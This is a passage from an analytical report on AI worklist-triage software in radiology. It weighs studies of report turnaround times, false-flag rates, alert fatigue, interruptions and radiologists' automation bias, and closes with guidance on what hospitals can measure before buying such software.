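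The pooled result points in the same direction as the Dallas result, but the size of the difference is somewhat doubtful because the pooled comparison is between reordering at some hospitals and pop-ups at others. A department with a long backlog has more reason to reorder and more minutes to save, so part of the 43.7% may be due to the backlog. The studies also measured different diseases from different starting points. Dallas is one of the few departments that have tried both methods on the same worklist, and the gap there between flagged and unflagged scans was about a quarter of the wait.

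The review's average time savings also vary by condition: 4.3 minutes for brain bleeds, 12.3 for lung clots, 20.5 for stroke and 29.7 for chest diseases. The lung-clot average matches the result of a single study to the decimal. That may be a coincidence, or that study may have most of the weight in the average.

### Twelve minutes for lung clots

Batra and colleagues (2023) studied their hospital's use of Aidoc's lung-clot software, which moved flagged CT scans to the top of the worklist. They compared October 2018 through March 2019, before the software was in use, with the same months a year later, which removes seasonal differences. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI Improve Triage of CT Pulmonary Angiography Exams for Acute PE* gives the sample as 2,501 examinations of 2,197 patients.

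They also split the turnaround time in two, which makes the result much easier to interpret. Applied Radiology's *Worklist Prioritized by AI Reduces CT Report Turnaround and Wait Times* gives these averages for scans that showed a clot:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, from the end of the examination to the start of the report | 33.4 | 21.4 |
| Reading, from the start of the report until it was available | 26.5 | 26.3 |
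| Turnaround, the sum of the two | 59.9 | 47.6 |

(Minutes.)

Nearly all the time saved came from shorter waits before reading, as queueing theory predicts when only the reading order changes. If reading time had fallen too, something else in the department might have changed. Imaging Technology News (2023) reported that during regular hours, the wait fell for routine scans but not for those ordered as urgent or STAT. Doctors had already moved those scans to the front of the queue, so the software could do little to shorten their wait.

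Including the Chicago results, Aidoc's lung-clot software has saved an average of about 3, 12 and 22 minutes, depending on the department and the time of day. Buyers therefore have reason to be cautious about a figure from another hospital, even for the same software.

Thompson and colleagues also report that in Chicago, the median turnaround time for scans with a clot fell by 13 minutes in work hours, from 35.4 to 22.4, while the average fell by 22 minutes. The average fell further because the longest delays shrank. Before the software, one scan in 40 took longer than 425 minutes; afterwards, one in 40 took longer than 199 minutes. Getting to the occasional scan that nobody has opened for hours may matter more to patients than saving minutes on a typical one. In off-hours, the median rose slightly, from 24.7 to 26.0 minutes.

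Other lung-clot studies have produced weaker results. Schmuelling and colleagues (2021) found a 7-minute difference that was not statistically significant. In the Alabama study, the average fell from 52.1 to 44.0 minutes (P = 0.11). That eight-minute drop is close to the twelve minutes in Batra's study, and a P value of 0.11 does not rule out a real saving. Both results therefore conflict with Batra's less than their lack of statistical significance suggests.

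Results vary far more for incidental clots, which are found on scans ordered for other reasons. Topff and colleagues (2023) reported that median turnaround time fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes, but a 2024 study by the Alabama group found no significant change. When routine scans have a five-day backlog, almost any method of finding the urgent ones will save a lot of time.

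### Emergency, inpatient and outpatient scans

In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, Ginat (2021) separated these groups for 8,723 head CTs at the University of Chicago. The brain-bleed software moved flagged scans up the worklist and displayed a flashing widget. Ginat measured how long completed scans waited before one of five participating radiologists opened them.

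| Patients | Flagged scans | Average wait, unflagged | Average wait, flagged | Median wait, unflagged | Median wait, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 201 of 3,599 | 85 | 72 | 16 | 14 |
| Inpatient | 1,457 of 3,587 | 390 | 352 | 298 | 298 |
| Outpatient | 39 of 418 | 674 | 70 | 326 | 35 |

(Minutes. Another 1,119 scans had no clear location.)

Flagged outpatients waited ten hours less on average than unflagged ones. Only 39 outpatient scans were flagged, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In the emergency department, flagged patients waited about 13 minutes less on average, and the median gap was 2 minutes. The 95% interval for the average gap, calculated from the published spread of the waits, runs from roughly a 13-minute delay to a 38-minute saving. The study is therefore weak evidence either way about emergency patients, whose scans make up almost all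 of a radiologist's overnight reading. Ginat thought emergency work was already too fast for the software to add much.

The software's speed also matters when the wait is short. Analysis took less than 3 minutes on average after the images reached Aidoc's server, which is negligible for an outpatient scan that waits eleven hours. But the median wait for emergency scans was 16 minutes, so radiologists had probably opened some of them before a flag could appear.

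For inpatient scans, the difference in average wait was statistically significant, but a typical scan waited about five hours whether or not it was flagged. Radiologists almost certainly did not always read flagged scans first. The software flagged 41% of inpatient scans, and many of those were probably follow-ups of bleeds that the doctors already knew about. Ginat noted that radiologists could look at selected images in the widget and postpone a case if the bleed seemed small or the flag seemed false. Some also preferred to finish the scan they were already reading.

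These figures all compare flagged with unflagged scans, so the correction from the Dallas study applies to them too. If the inpatient head CTs had formed a queue of their own, the 38-minute gap would mean a saving of about 22 minutes. The comparison also assumes that both groups would have waited equally long without the software. That is doubtful, because a technologist who sees a large bleed on the scanner's screen may call the radiologist anyway.

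In an early three-month experiment at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (*Advanced machine learning in action*, 2018) let their software upgrade head CTs from "routine" to "stat" when it detected a bleed. El Rai and colleagues cite a fall in median time to detection from 512 to 19 minutes, apparently from this experiment. As in Ginat's outpatient group, most of the saving was possible because routine scans had been waiting for hours.

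### When every scan speeds up

A more recent deployment at Eunpyeong St. Mary's Hospital in Seoul shows how a before-and-after study can mislead. In *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists’ workflow* (2025), two general radiologists read 541 head CTs in the 35 days before the hospital introduced software to detect brain bleeds and 415 in the 35 days after. With the software in place, the worklist displayed a score from 0 to 100 for the probability of a bleed, and the radiologists chose their own reading order.

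The average turnaround time for scans with a bleed fell from 1,452 to 870 minutes, a saving of almost ten hours. But for scans without a bleed it fell from 2,084 to 1,184, which is fifteen hours. Reordering should make those patients wait longer, so something else must have sped up the department, perhaps the lighter load or the end of the holiday season. (The "before" averages are also inconsistent with the overall average of 1,610 minutes, since 87% of the scans had no bleed. At least one is wrong, but no plausible correction removes the improvement for bleed-free scans.)

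The researchers treated the turnaround times as preliminary and based their main analysis on the order in which scans were read each day. On days with a median of 12 scans, a scan with a bleed moved from about seventh place to first or second. Before the software was introduced, radiologists read scans roughly in order of arrival, with a correlation of 0.61 between arrival order and reading order. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.01. Reading order is much more convincing evidence than turnaround times because speeding up every scan equally would not change it.

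The result also complicates the finding from Dallas, where a mark in the worklist had no effect until the practice used it to reorder the scans. In Seoul, a visible score was enough, perhaps because the radiologists there faced something like a day's batch of scans and could pick the highest scores first, whereas the Dallas queue moved every 15 minutes.

Before-and-after comparisons are weakest when the hospital changes several things at once. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) report a 90.6% reduction in turnaround time for chest X-rays in Singapore, but they combined worklist reordering with AI-drafted reports. They also measured from the start of the radiologist's reading session, whereas Batra and Ginat measured from the end of the scan, so their percentage cannot be compared with Batra's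 or Ginat's.

### The 2025 debate over emergency worklists

In February 2025, the *American Journal of Roentgenology* published two opinion pieces debating AI triage in emergency radiology. *Radiologists debate the merits of AI for work list triage*, in Radiology Business, summarises them. Both sides had researched brain-bleed software. Manoj Tanwar, who co-wrote the Alabama study, and Sandeep Bodduluri argued against AI triage. Sowmya Mahalingam and Melissa Davis of Yale argued for it, and Davis had earlier led a study that found a decrease in turnaround time.

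Tanwar and Bodduluri argued that radiology practices already provide 24-hour coverage without AI, through their own staff or contractors, and that long worklists are "becoming less and less common", which leaves less for AI to reorder. They added that nobody has settled who should pay for the software, that payments to radiologists have been falling, and that reports have not become faster, at least for brain bleeds. They also worried that the radiologist, the hospital and the vendor may dispute who is liable when software fails to flag a critical scan or ranks a harmless one above it.

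Mahalingam and Davis described almost the opposite working conditions, with rising examination volumes, too few radiologists, and many of them working remotely. Technologists used to warn the radiologist about an alarming scan or a deteriorating patient, but they are now too stretched for a department to depend on it. Software can take over some of that role. Mahalingam and Davis accepted that false flags waste time and may cause alert fatigue. To address this, Yale's system tags follow-up scans of known bleeds, and radiologists can check a heat map to judge whether a flag is genuine. They thought that, for most practices, faster reports and a faster emergency department justified a few false flags.

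The disagreement is largely about how long scans wait, which any hospital can look up. Tanwar and Bodduluri are probably right about speed where an emergency radiologist opens nearly every scan within ten minutes, but Mahalingam and Davis have the better case where scans sometimes wait two hours on a Saturday night. The Chicago results showed a clear saving in one part of the week and none in the other, which suggests that both can be right about the same department. The liability objection applies even without a backlog, and a long queue makes it worse because a patient whose bleed the software misses then waits longer.

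Published studies may not represent the hospitals with the most to gain. Thompson and colleagues point out that large academic centres are best placed to run and publish such studies, but also tend to have more radiologists and other triage arrangements. A small hospital with one radiologist could save more time than most of the literature reports, though the evidence for this comes mainly from the models.

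### From faster reports to better outcomes

Few studies have followed patients far enough to show whether a faster report leads to earlier treatment or a better recovery.

The most favourable evidence comes from Sheba Medical Center in Israel, where Daniel Raskin and colleagues compared patients with brain bleeds in the year before and the year after the emergency department adopted triage software. Ridley (2021), in *AI detection of intracranial hemorrhage saves lives*, reported from a conference that deaths, readmissions and disability had all decreased. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* is the published account of the study, which was a retrospective cohort study without randomisation. Still, there was an obvious way for reordering to help, because radiologists had previously read scans in order of arrival.

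Still, a hospital can change a lot in a year, including its surgeons and treatment protocols. The mix of diagnosed patients can change too. Suppose 25 of 100 patients with a diagnosed bleed die in the first year. The second year has the same numbers, except that the software also helps radiologists find 20 small bleeds they would previously have missed, and one of those patients dies. Mortality falls from 25% to about 22%, although nobody has lived longer because of the software. I wouldn't assume this happened at Sheba, but a before-and-after comparison of diagnosed patients can't rule it out.

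Davis's study measured patients' length of stay as well as report turnaround time. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology*, turnaround time fell from 67 to 59 minutes and length of stay from 471 to 425. Getting reports 8 minutes sooner may have contributed to the 46-minute drop in length of stay, but most of the drop probably had another cause.

Nine months after the software was installed, Schmuelling and colleagues found no significant effect on how quickly radiologists communicated lung clots or how long patients spent in the emergency department. In Seoul, disability scores did not differ between the two periods, but this is very weak evidence about bleeds because the comparison covered all patients, and only about one in eight had a bleed. The treating physicians also didn't use the software.

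There is better evidence for stroke that alerts can speed up treatment. El Rai and colleagues cite a cohort in which arterial puncture began 23 minutes sooner. That result involved software for blocked arteries and alerts to the treatment team, so it doesn't carry over to a worklist that only changes which scan a radiologist opens next. For brain bleeds and lung clots, reordering the worklist can shorten the wait in a busy department, but nobody has shown convincingly that it saves lives.

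### What to measure before buying

A hospital can work out the largest saving it could possibly get from its own records, before it talks to a vendor. It needs the wait time $w_i$ of each past scan that showed the finding, the time $a$ that the software takes to return a result (including the transfer of images), and its sensitivity $Se$. No flag can speed up a scan before the flag exists, so the average saving cannot exceed

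$$Se \times \text{average of } \max(w_i - a,\ 0).$$

If three scans waited 2, 15 and 60 minutes, software that needs 3 minutes could save at most 0, 12 and 57 minutes, an average of 23. If the software catches 90% of cases, the maximum average saving is $0.9 \times 23$, or about 21 minutes. The real saving will be smaller, because the radiologist usually has to finish another scan first. A hospital where the maximum is 4 minutes has little reason to buy the software for speed.

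The hospital should do this calculation separately for emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients, for each order priority, and for day, night and weekend, because a single average can hide a long Saturday queue if weekdays are quiet. If the archive does not record when radiologists open scans, the hospital should fix that first. Seyam, Weikert and colleagues also timed the communication of the finding, the consultation with another specialty and the patient's stay in the emergency department. These times would show whether a faster report also speeds up the patient's care.

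These measurements also help hospitals choose how to deliver AI flags. Where routine scans wait for hours, reordering has the best evidence, and a hospital should insist that the flag change the order of the main worklist rather than appear in a separate window. If radiologists read in daily batches and choose their own order, a visible score may work equally well. Where nearly all urgent scans are already read promptly, neither method helps much, and pop-ups also interrupt radiologists. For a department with both kinds of work, it would make sense to reorder the routine queue and leave the emergency queue alone at first.

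A trial period needs a measure of success that can show a change within a realistic time. Waits in Ginat's emergency department varied so much, with a standard deviation of nearly 200 minutes, that detecting a 12-minute change in the average would take more than 3,000 scans with a bleed before the software was introduced and as many after. At about 20 flagged emergency scans a month, each period would last over a decade. Measuring the share of positive scans that a radiologist opens within, say, 15 minutes would take far fewer scans. About 170 positive scans in each period would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 65%, which would take eight or nine months at the same rate.

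The hospital could switch reordering on and off in randomly chosen weeks instead of comparing one year with the next. Changes in staffing and volume would then affect both sets of weeks about equally. The hospital should also record how long unflagged patients wait, including those whose scans turn out to show the finding.

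## False flags, added work and alert fatigue

Before buying a triage product, a hospital can estimate how many flags its radiologists will have to handle in return for the minutes saved. It needs only the number of scans in a shift, the prevalence of the finding, and the software's sensitivity and specificity.

### Estimating flags per shift

If the software analyzes $N$ scans in a shift, the expected numbers are

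$$\text{true flags} = N\pi\,Se, \qquad \text{false flags} = N(1-\pi)(1-Sp).$$

With the 90% sensitivity and specificity of the earlier example, a shift with 100 head CTs, 10% of them showing a bleed, produces 9 true flags and 9 false ones. If only 2% show a bleed, it produces 1.8 true flags and 9.8 false ones, and the positive predictive value falls from 50% to about 16%. The total number of flags drops from 18 to 11.6, but staff check more than five false flags for every true one, and in about one shift in six every flag is false.

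A hospital in Rhode Island had this problem with software that detects blocked brain arteries. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2024) describes 27 days in which 48 emergency patients had the relevant scan and 2 had a blockage. The software caught both, and its specificity was 92%, but only a third of its flags were correct. The manufacturer had reported 95–98%, from groups in which about half the patients had a blockage. Radiologists thought the software was inaccurate, and the hospital stopped using it.

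Scaringi and colleagues attribute this to a cognitive bias, the "accuracy paradox", and recommend showing radiologists figures based on local prevalence. That is good advice, but the radiologists were not obviously mistaken. Someone who receives a flag cares how often flags are right, and two-thirds of these were wrong. The numbers work out to only about four false flags in four weeks, so a high proportion of false flags may put people off even when they add very little work.

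The number of false flags depends on a tool's specificity as well as on prevalence. Weissflog, Keller and colleagues (2025) found published specificities from 83% to 97.7% for brain-bleed products in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*. At 2% prevalence, a tool with 83% specificity would raise about 17 false flags per 100 scans, compared with about 2 at 97.7%.

Now suppose the department adds a product for lung clots and another for fractures of the neck, both with the same 90% accuracy figures.

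| Product | Scans per shift | Prevalence | True flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 100 | 2% | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| Lung clot | 40 | 10% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Neck fracture | 50 | 2% | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| All three | 190 | | 6.3 | 18.3 |

During an eight-hour shift, a flag appears every 41 minutes with one product and every 20 minutes with three. With three products, about three in four flags are false. When several products analyze the same scan, the patient's chance of getting a false flag also rises. If three products each wrongly flag 10% of healthy scans, and their errors are independent, 27% of healthy scans get at least one false flag.

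People use "alert fatigue" to mean the time lost to checking false flags, the interruption to reading another scan, or a weaker response to later alerts. This report uses it only for the weaker response. Radiology studies have directly measured the lost time, and experiments have tested interruptions other than AI flags, but there is hardly any research on weaker responses.

### Time spent checking

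The best data on checking time come from radiologists who read scans remotely for US veterans' hospitals. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024), led by Andrew Del Gaizo, covered 61,704 consecutive head CTs read between January 2023 and February 2024 using software that flags brain bleeds. The software had a sensitivity of 75.6% and a specificity of 92.1%. Only 2.7% of all scans showed a bleed, so just 21.1% of flagged scans had one (the positive predictive value).

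| Scans | Number | Average read | Median read |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bleed, before the software | 49,007 | 8:25 | 6:48 |
| No bleed, not flagged | 52,281 | 8:38 | 6:53 |
| No bleed, flagged | 4,464 | 9:40 | 8:07 |
| Bleed, flagged | 1,192 | 13:34 | 12:30 |
| Bleed, not flagged | 384 | 14:23 | 13:35 |

(Read times in minutes and seconds.)

The median reading time was 1 minute 14 seconds longer for falsely flagged scans than for unflagged scans without a bleed. It was 1 minute 5 seconds longer for scans with bleeds that the software missed than for those with bleeds it caught.

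Radiologists would probably have spent some of this time on the same scans anyway. Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024) list calcifications, old strokes, the after-effects of surgery and image artifacts among the causes of false flags in *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, a description of the study's data. A radiologist would check many of these again even without the software. Bleeds that the software missed are likely to be small or faint, which could also explain why those scans took longer to read. A fairer test would run the software on scans from before its introduction, find the ones it flags by mistake, and check whether radiologists were already slow to read them.

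Taken at face value, the average delay of 62 seconds per false flag adds up to 77 hours over the 14 months. That is a little under 1% of all reading time, or about 4 minutes for every bleed the software correctly flagged. As in the earlier queue calculation, that much extra work matters mainly where radiologists have almost no spare time.

Unflagged scans without a bleed took only 13 extra seconds each, but there were so many that the extra time totaled 189 hours. Radiologists may have spent a few seconds looking at the software's result each time, or the patients or staff may have changed since the earlier period.

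The accuracy figures also slightly overstate the software's performance, because the researchers left out the 3,383 scans (5.5%) on which it returned an error. If bleeds were as common in those scans as in the rest, the software flagged about 71% of all bleeds rather than 76%.

Other software has done better on similar patients. An abstract on the manufacturer's website, Aidoc's *AI driven triage of intracranial hemorrhage on ED head CT*, reports 632 flags from 14,707 emergency head CTs at three hospitals, of which 39% were false. At least 2.6% of those scans showed a bleed, much as in the veterans' network, but the counts imply a specificity of around 98%. Those six extra points are the main reason why most of its flags were true. (A vendor will naturally choose which abstracts to host.)

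Read times leave out work done by other people. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, which reports interviews about chest X-ray software in England's health service, one radiologist described saving flagged scans of young patients and asking a colleague to look at them. Without the software, the radiologist would have called the scans normal and moved on. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that triage software can slow radiology down because somebody has to sort the true detections from the false ones.

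### A survey of the veterans' radiologists

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, 2026) reports an anonymous follow-up survey about the same software. Sixty-five radiologists, 23 of them neuroradiologists, rated 15 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

| Statement, in short | Agreed |
|---|---|
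| False flags are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| Time spent reviewing false flags outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| The software identifies most bleeds correctly | 32.3% |
| It has reduced my reading time | 10.8% |
| It makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% |
| Frequent false flags make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% |
| It has improved the quality of care | 20.0% |
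| I would recommend that we keep using it | 29.2% |

Del Gaizo had chosen in advance to treat the statement about time outweighing benefits as the main one. About half of the neuroradiologists agreed with it, compared with a quarter of the others (P = 0.03). Neuroradiologists may gain less from a second look at a brain scan, though the groups are small.

The survey counted neutral answers as not agreeing, so some of those who didn't agree may have been neutral. The paper doesn't report how many radiologists received the survey, and annoyed users may have been more likely to answer. Still, only a third thought the software identified most bleeds, even though it had caught three-quarters of them in the same network. Radiologists see every false flag, but a correct flag on a bleed they had already spotted makes little impression on them.

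In the free-text comments, 22 respondents complained about false flags, often from calcification or artifacts. Seven wrote that results arrived late or were missing when they dictated the report, and one respondent wrote that the software "could potentially 'frame' me." When a flag arrives late, the radiologist has to reopen a finished case or leave a disagreement on record.

The radiologists saw the software's result as an overlay while reading. Some suggested that the software would be more useful for prioritising scans or assigning them to particular readers. The survey is therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of visible flags than about the value of triage. It also included no question about whether people had become slower to act on flags.

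### Interrupting the scan in hand

Radiologists already work with frequent interruptions. *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* (Drew, Williams and colleagues, 2018) cites studies that found an interruption every 4 to 12 minutes in working hours, and an average of 72 phone calls in a 12-hour night shift. If all the flags from the three products above appeared on every radiologist's screen, they would add about three interruptions an hour to the six from phone calls on a night shift.

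Drew and colleagues tested how one interruption affects radiologists. In their first experiment, 18 radiologists at the University of Utah worked through 11 cases under time pressure. About three minutes into certain difficult CT scans, the phone rang and they heard a recorded request from a doctor for a quick opinion on a patient in another worklist. The interruption closely resembles leaving one scan to open a flagged one.

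Radiologists took 11.1 minutes to read the first interrupted scan, compared with 8.8 for an uninterrupted one, excluding the time spent on the other patient. The second interruption did not add reading time. Accuracy on the first pair of scans was 44% with the interruption and 61% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment this small could easily miss a real effect. Eye-tracking glasses showed that radiologists returning to a scan looked more at their dictated notes and less at the images.

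In one case, six of ten uninterrupted radiologists found a broken breastbone, but only one of the eight who took a call did, and five of those eight never looked at the area. The researchers chose this case after seeing the results, so the finding needs to be replicated. In a second experiment, 16 radiologists stopped to fill in a short paper form and lost no measurable time. Drew and colleagues think that looking at another patient's images disrupts a visual search more than unrelated paperwork does.

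Other experiments on interruptions have produced more consistent results for reading time than for accuracy. In *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, Williams and Drew (2017) interrupted volunteers who were searching chest CTs for nodules. The interruptions lengthened the searches without improving accuracy or how much of the lung the volunteers covered. In *The Impact of Interruptions on Chest Radiograph Interpretation*, 23 radiologists looked for collapsed lungs on 30 X-rays and were interrupted for 30 seconds on some of them. They took longer when interrupted and were more inclined to call an X-ray normal, so they missed more subtle cases but made fewer errors on healthy patients. In contrast, nine specialists who read 150 mammograms recalled more women when interrupted and were less accurate, according to Health Imaging's *Interruptions during mammogram reading increase inaccuracies,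 radiologist burnout*.

Evidence from real shifts fits the idea that interruptions cause errors. Balint, Steenburg and Lin (2014) compared phone logs with on-call residents' errors in *Do telephone call interruptions have an impact on radiology resident diagnostic accuracy?* One more call than usual in the preceding hour was associated with 12% higher odds of a major discrepancy, according to Health Imaging's *Bad call*. But the phone rings most when the department is busiest, and residents may make more mistakes then anyway.

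None of these studies used an AI alert as the interruption. Glancing at a pop-up takes a second or two and probably delays a radiologist less than a phone call. But the Utah experiment suggests that radiologists who open the flagged scan may need up to two minutes to find their place again, at least until they get used to the interruption.

### Slower responses to later alerts

To demonstrate alert fatigue in radiology, a study would have to show that radiologists take longer to open flagged scans after many false flags. No such study seems to have been published, so the argument for alert fatigue in radiology relies on evidence from other alarms and other staff.

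Bonafide, Lin and colleagues provide the closest equivalent in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, because they measured response time in minutes. In 2012 and 2013 they filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ward needed no action. They timed how long nurses who were out of the room took to check on a potentially critical alarm, and counted how many alarms from the same patient had needed no action in the previous two hours.

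| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, median | Intensive care, 75% answered | Ward, median | Ward, 75% answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

(Minutes.)

In intensive care, the median response became ten times slower. On the ward, the median barely changed, but after 80 or more needless alarms, a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for almost an hour.

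The researchers could not adjust for workload, which leaves other explanations open. A nurse who is busy with another child responds late, and the unattended monitor keeps sounding in the meantime, so the slow response could be causing the alarms. The nurse may also respond slowly because they know this child's sensor is loose.

Findings on electronic reminders are more mixed. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analyzed almost 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

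But much of the 30% drop may reflect limited time. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If a clinician always had time to act on exactly one, an increase from 3.2 to 4.2 reminders would lower their acceptance rate by a relative 24%, even without any added fatigue.

Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders over time and found no general decline in clinicians' response. Only the response to a flu-vaccine reminder peaked and then fell, probably because patients were getting the vaccine elsewhere. They could learn little from drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% from the start. However, they cite another study in which doctors' response to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

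These results only partly apply to radiology. Even the least exposed nurses had up to 29 needless alarms in two hours, while the three products above would produce about five false flags in that time. Nurses and primary-care clinicians often got repeated alerts about the same patient, whereas most AI flags concern a new patient. A doctor who dismisses a drug alert may never think of it again, but a radiologist who ignores a flag will still read the scan when its turn comes. The likely harm is therefore delay, which is serious for a bleed or a stroke but easier to recover from than an omission. But the Rhode Island radiologists lost faith in their software after very few false flags, so radiologists may respond less to flags even when few are false.

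### When ignoring a flag is sensible

Much of this behaviour may be reasonable judgement rather than fatigue. If five flags in six are false, it makes sense for a radiologist to finish the current scan before looking at the next flag. The nurses at the children's hospital seem to have been selective in this way. In a later study by Bonafide's group, they responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that useless alerts caused no fatigue because staff didn't rely on them.

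The objection holds for interruptions, but it doesn't justify ignoring flags altogether. At 2% prevalence, a flagged scan in the example has a 16% chance of showing a bleed, compared with about 0.2% for an unflagged one, so the flagged scan is almost 70 times as likely to be urgent. That difference may not justify abandoning a half-read scan, but it's easily enough to justify opening the flagged scan next.

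People may also respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, a pattern called probability matching that Ancker and colleagues mention. This is less sensible than it looks, because if all flags look alike and opening one promptly is worthwhile, so is opening the rest promptly. If 16% of flags are true, a radiologist who responds promptly to only 16% of them leaves most of the bleeds waiting.

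A hospital could tell sensible discounting of flags from alert fatigue, mostly with data it already has. It would need the time each flag appeared, the time a radiologist opened the scan, the number of scans waiting, the final diagnosis, and the flags that radiologist had recently seen. A run of five false flags is largely luck, and an experienced user who knows roughly how often the software is wrong should hardly react to it. If that user still takes longer to open the next flagged scan, at the same workload and hour of the shift, fatigue is the better explanation. A steady delay that shrinks after an update makes the flags more reliable would suggest sensible discounting.

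Comparing response times for true and false flags would also help. Radiologists who can see a preview image may be postponing only the flags that look wrong. If so, they should still respond quickly to true flags, whereas fatigue would slow their response to both.

Whether radiologists are sensibly discounting unreliable flags or are simply tired, a patient with a bleed waits just as long, but the hospital should respond differently. Telling radiologists to pay more attention will probably fail if they are discounting sensibly, and the hospital needs more reliable flags. If they are tired, fewer alerts or shorter shifts might help, even with the same software.

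### What the remedies cost

Raising the threshold for a flag is the most direct remedy. The following table applies the standard bell-curve model of accuracy to 1,000 head CTs, 20 of which show a bleed, starting from 90% sensitivity and specificity.

| Specificity | Sensitivity | False flags | Bleeds flagged | Bleeds not flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 98 | 18.0 | 2.0 | 16% |
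| 95% | 82% | 49 | 16.4 | 3.6 | 25% |
| 98% | 69% | 20 | 13.9 | 6.1 | 42% |

The first step removes 31 false flags for each additional bleed that goes unflagged, and the second removes only 12. Whether either step is worthwhile depends on how long an unflagged scan waits to be read. A stricter threshold does patients little harm in a department that opens every emergency scan within ten minutes, but the 98% setting looks much worse where unflagged scans wait for hours. The hospital should also ask whether the vendor allows it to change the threshold.

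Suppressing flags for known findings, such as a bleed that the team is already treating, would remove some unnecessary alerts. In Aidoc's abstract, 54 of the 632 flags were for follow-up scans of known bleeds, so suppression would remove about 9% of the flags. It would remove none of the false ones, and their share would rise from 39% to 42%. Inpatient wards have more follow-up scans, so suppression would remove more flags there. But a doctor often repeats a scan because the patient has got worse, and the bleed may have grown or a second one may have appeared. Marking the flag as "known bleed" without a pop-up is safer than hiding it, though it still depends on the software finding and correctly interpreting the earlier report.

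*Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a radiologist using three products, each with its own place on the screen and its own definition of "urgent". Lior Eshel, whose company sells a platform for combining such products, says workflows break when a second one is added. Merging the alerts into a single list would save some clicking and logging in, but it would hardly reduce their number, because most false flags fall on different scans. If three products each wrongly flag 10 of 100 healthy scans, independently, merging reduces 30 alerts to about 27. Somebody also has to decide how a suspected lung clot ranks against a suspected bleed, and a fault in the shared platform can stop alerts from every product at once.

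Reordering the worklist without a pop-up eliminates interruptions, but radiologists still have to check the false flags if they can see them while reading. It also loses the time an interruption can save, which was almost 8 minutes per flagged patient in the earlier example with one radiologist. A silent change in the worklist doesn't help when the only radiologist has left the room.

A department could combine two of these remedies by moving every flagged scan up silently and reserving pop-ups for the strictest threshold. With the figures in the table, 116 scans per 1,000 would move up, but only about 34 would trigger a pop-up, and 42% of those pop-ups would be true alerts. About 4 of the 18 flagged bleeds would move up without a pop-up. Radiologists might start to treat flags without pop-ups as probably false and take less care over those 4.

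## How an AI result changes what the radiologist sees and decides

An AI flag that stays on the screen during the reading gives the radiologist a second opinion to weigh. Several research groups have tested how far radiologists follow AI results that are wrong, and another has compared flags with signed reports over five years in working hospitals.

### Following a wrong suggestion

The largest effect comes from an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. As Sánchez (2026) describes it in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which ranges from a normal breast to near-certain cancer. Beside each mammogram was a suggested grade, which the researchers had prepared themselves but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists'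 trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

(Share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.)

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that the middle column gives accuracy with correct advice, so the table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without advice. If inexperienced readers would have graded 60% correctly on their own, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 40 points and correct advice raised it by 20. The boundaries between BI-RADS grades are also unclear, so advice can probably move a reader to the next grade more easily than it can make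 them see a bleed that isn't there.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) is a study of a commercial product and its real mistakes. Nine radiologists in Munich looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst, on 20 MR scans of the brain. The group included three residents with a year or less in neuroradiology, three board-certified radiologists and three board-certified neuroradiologists. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. On half of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, usually a loop in a vessel or a funnel-shaped branching point.

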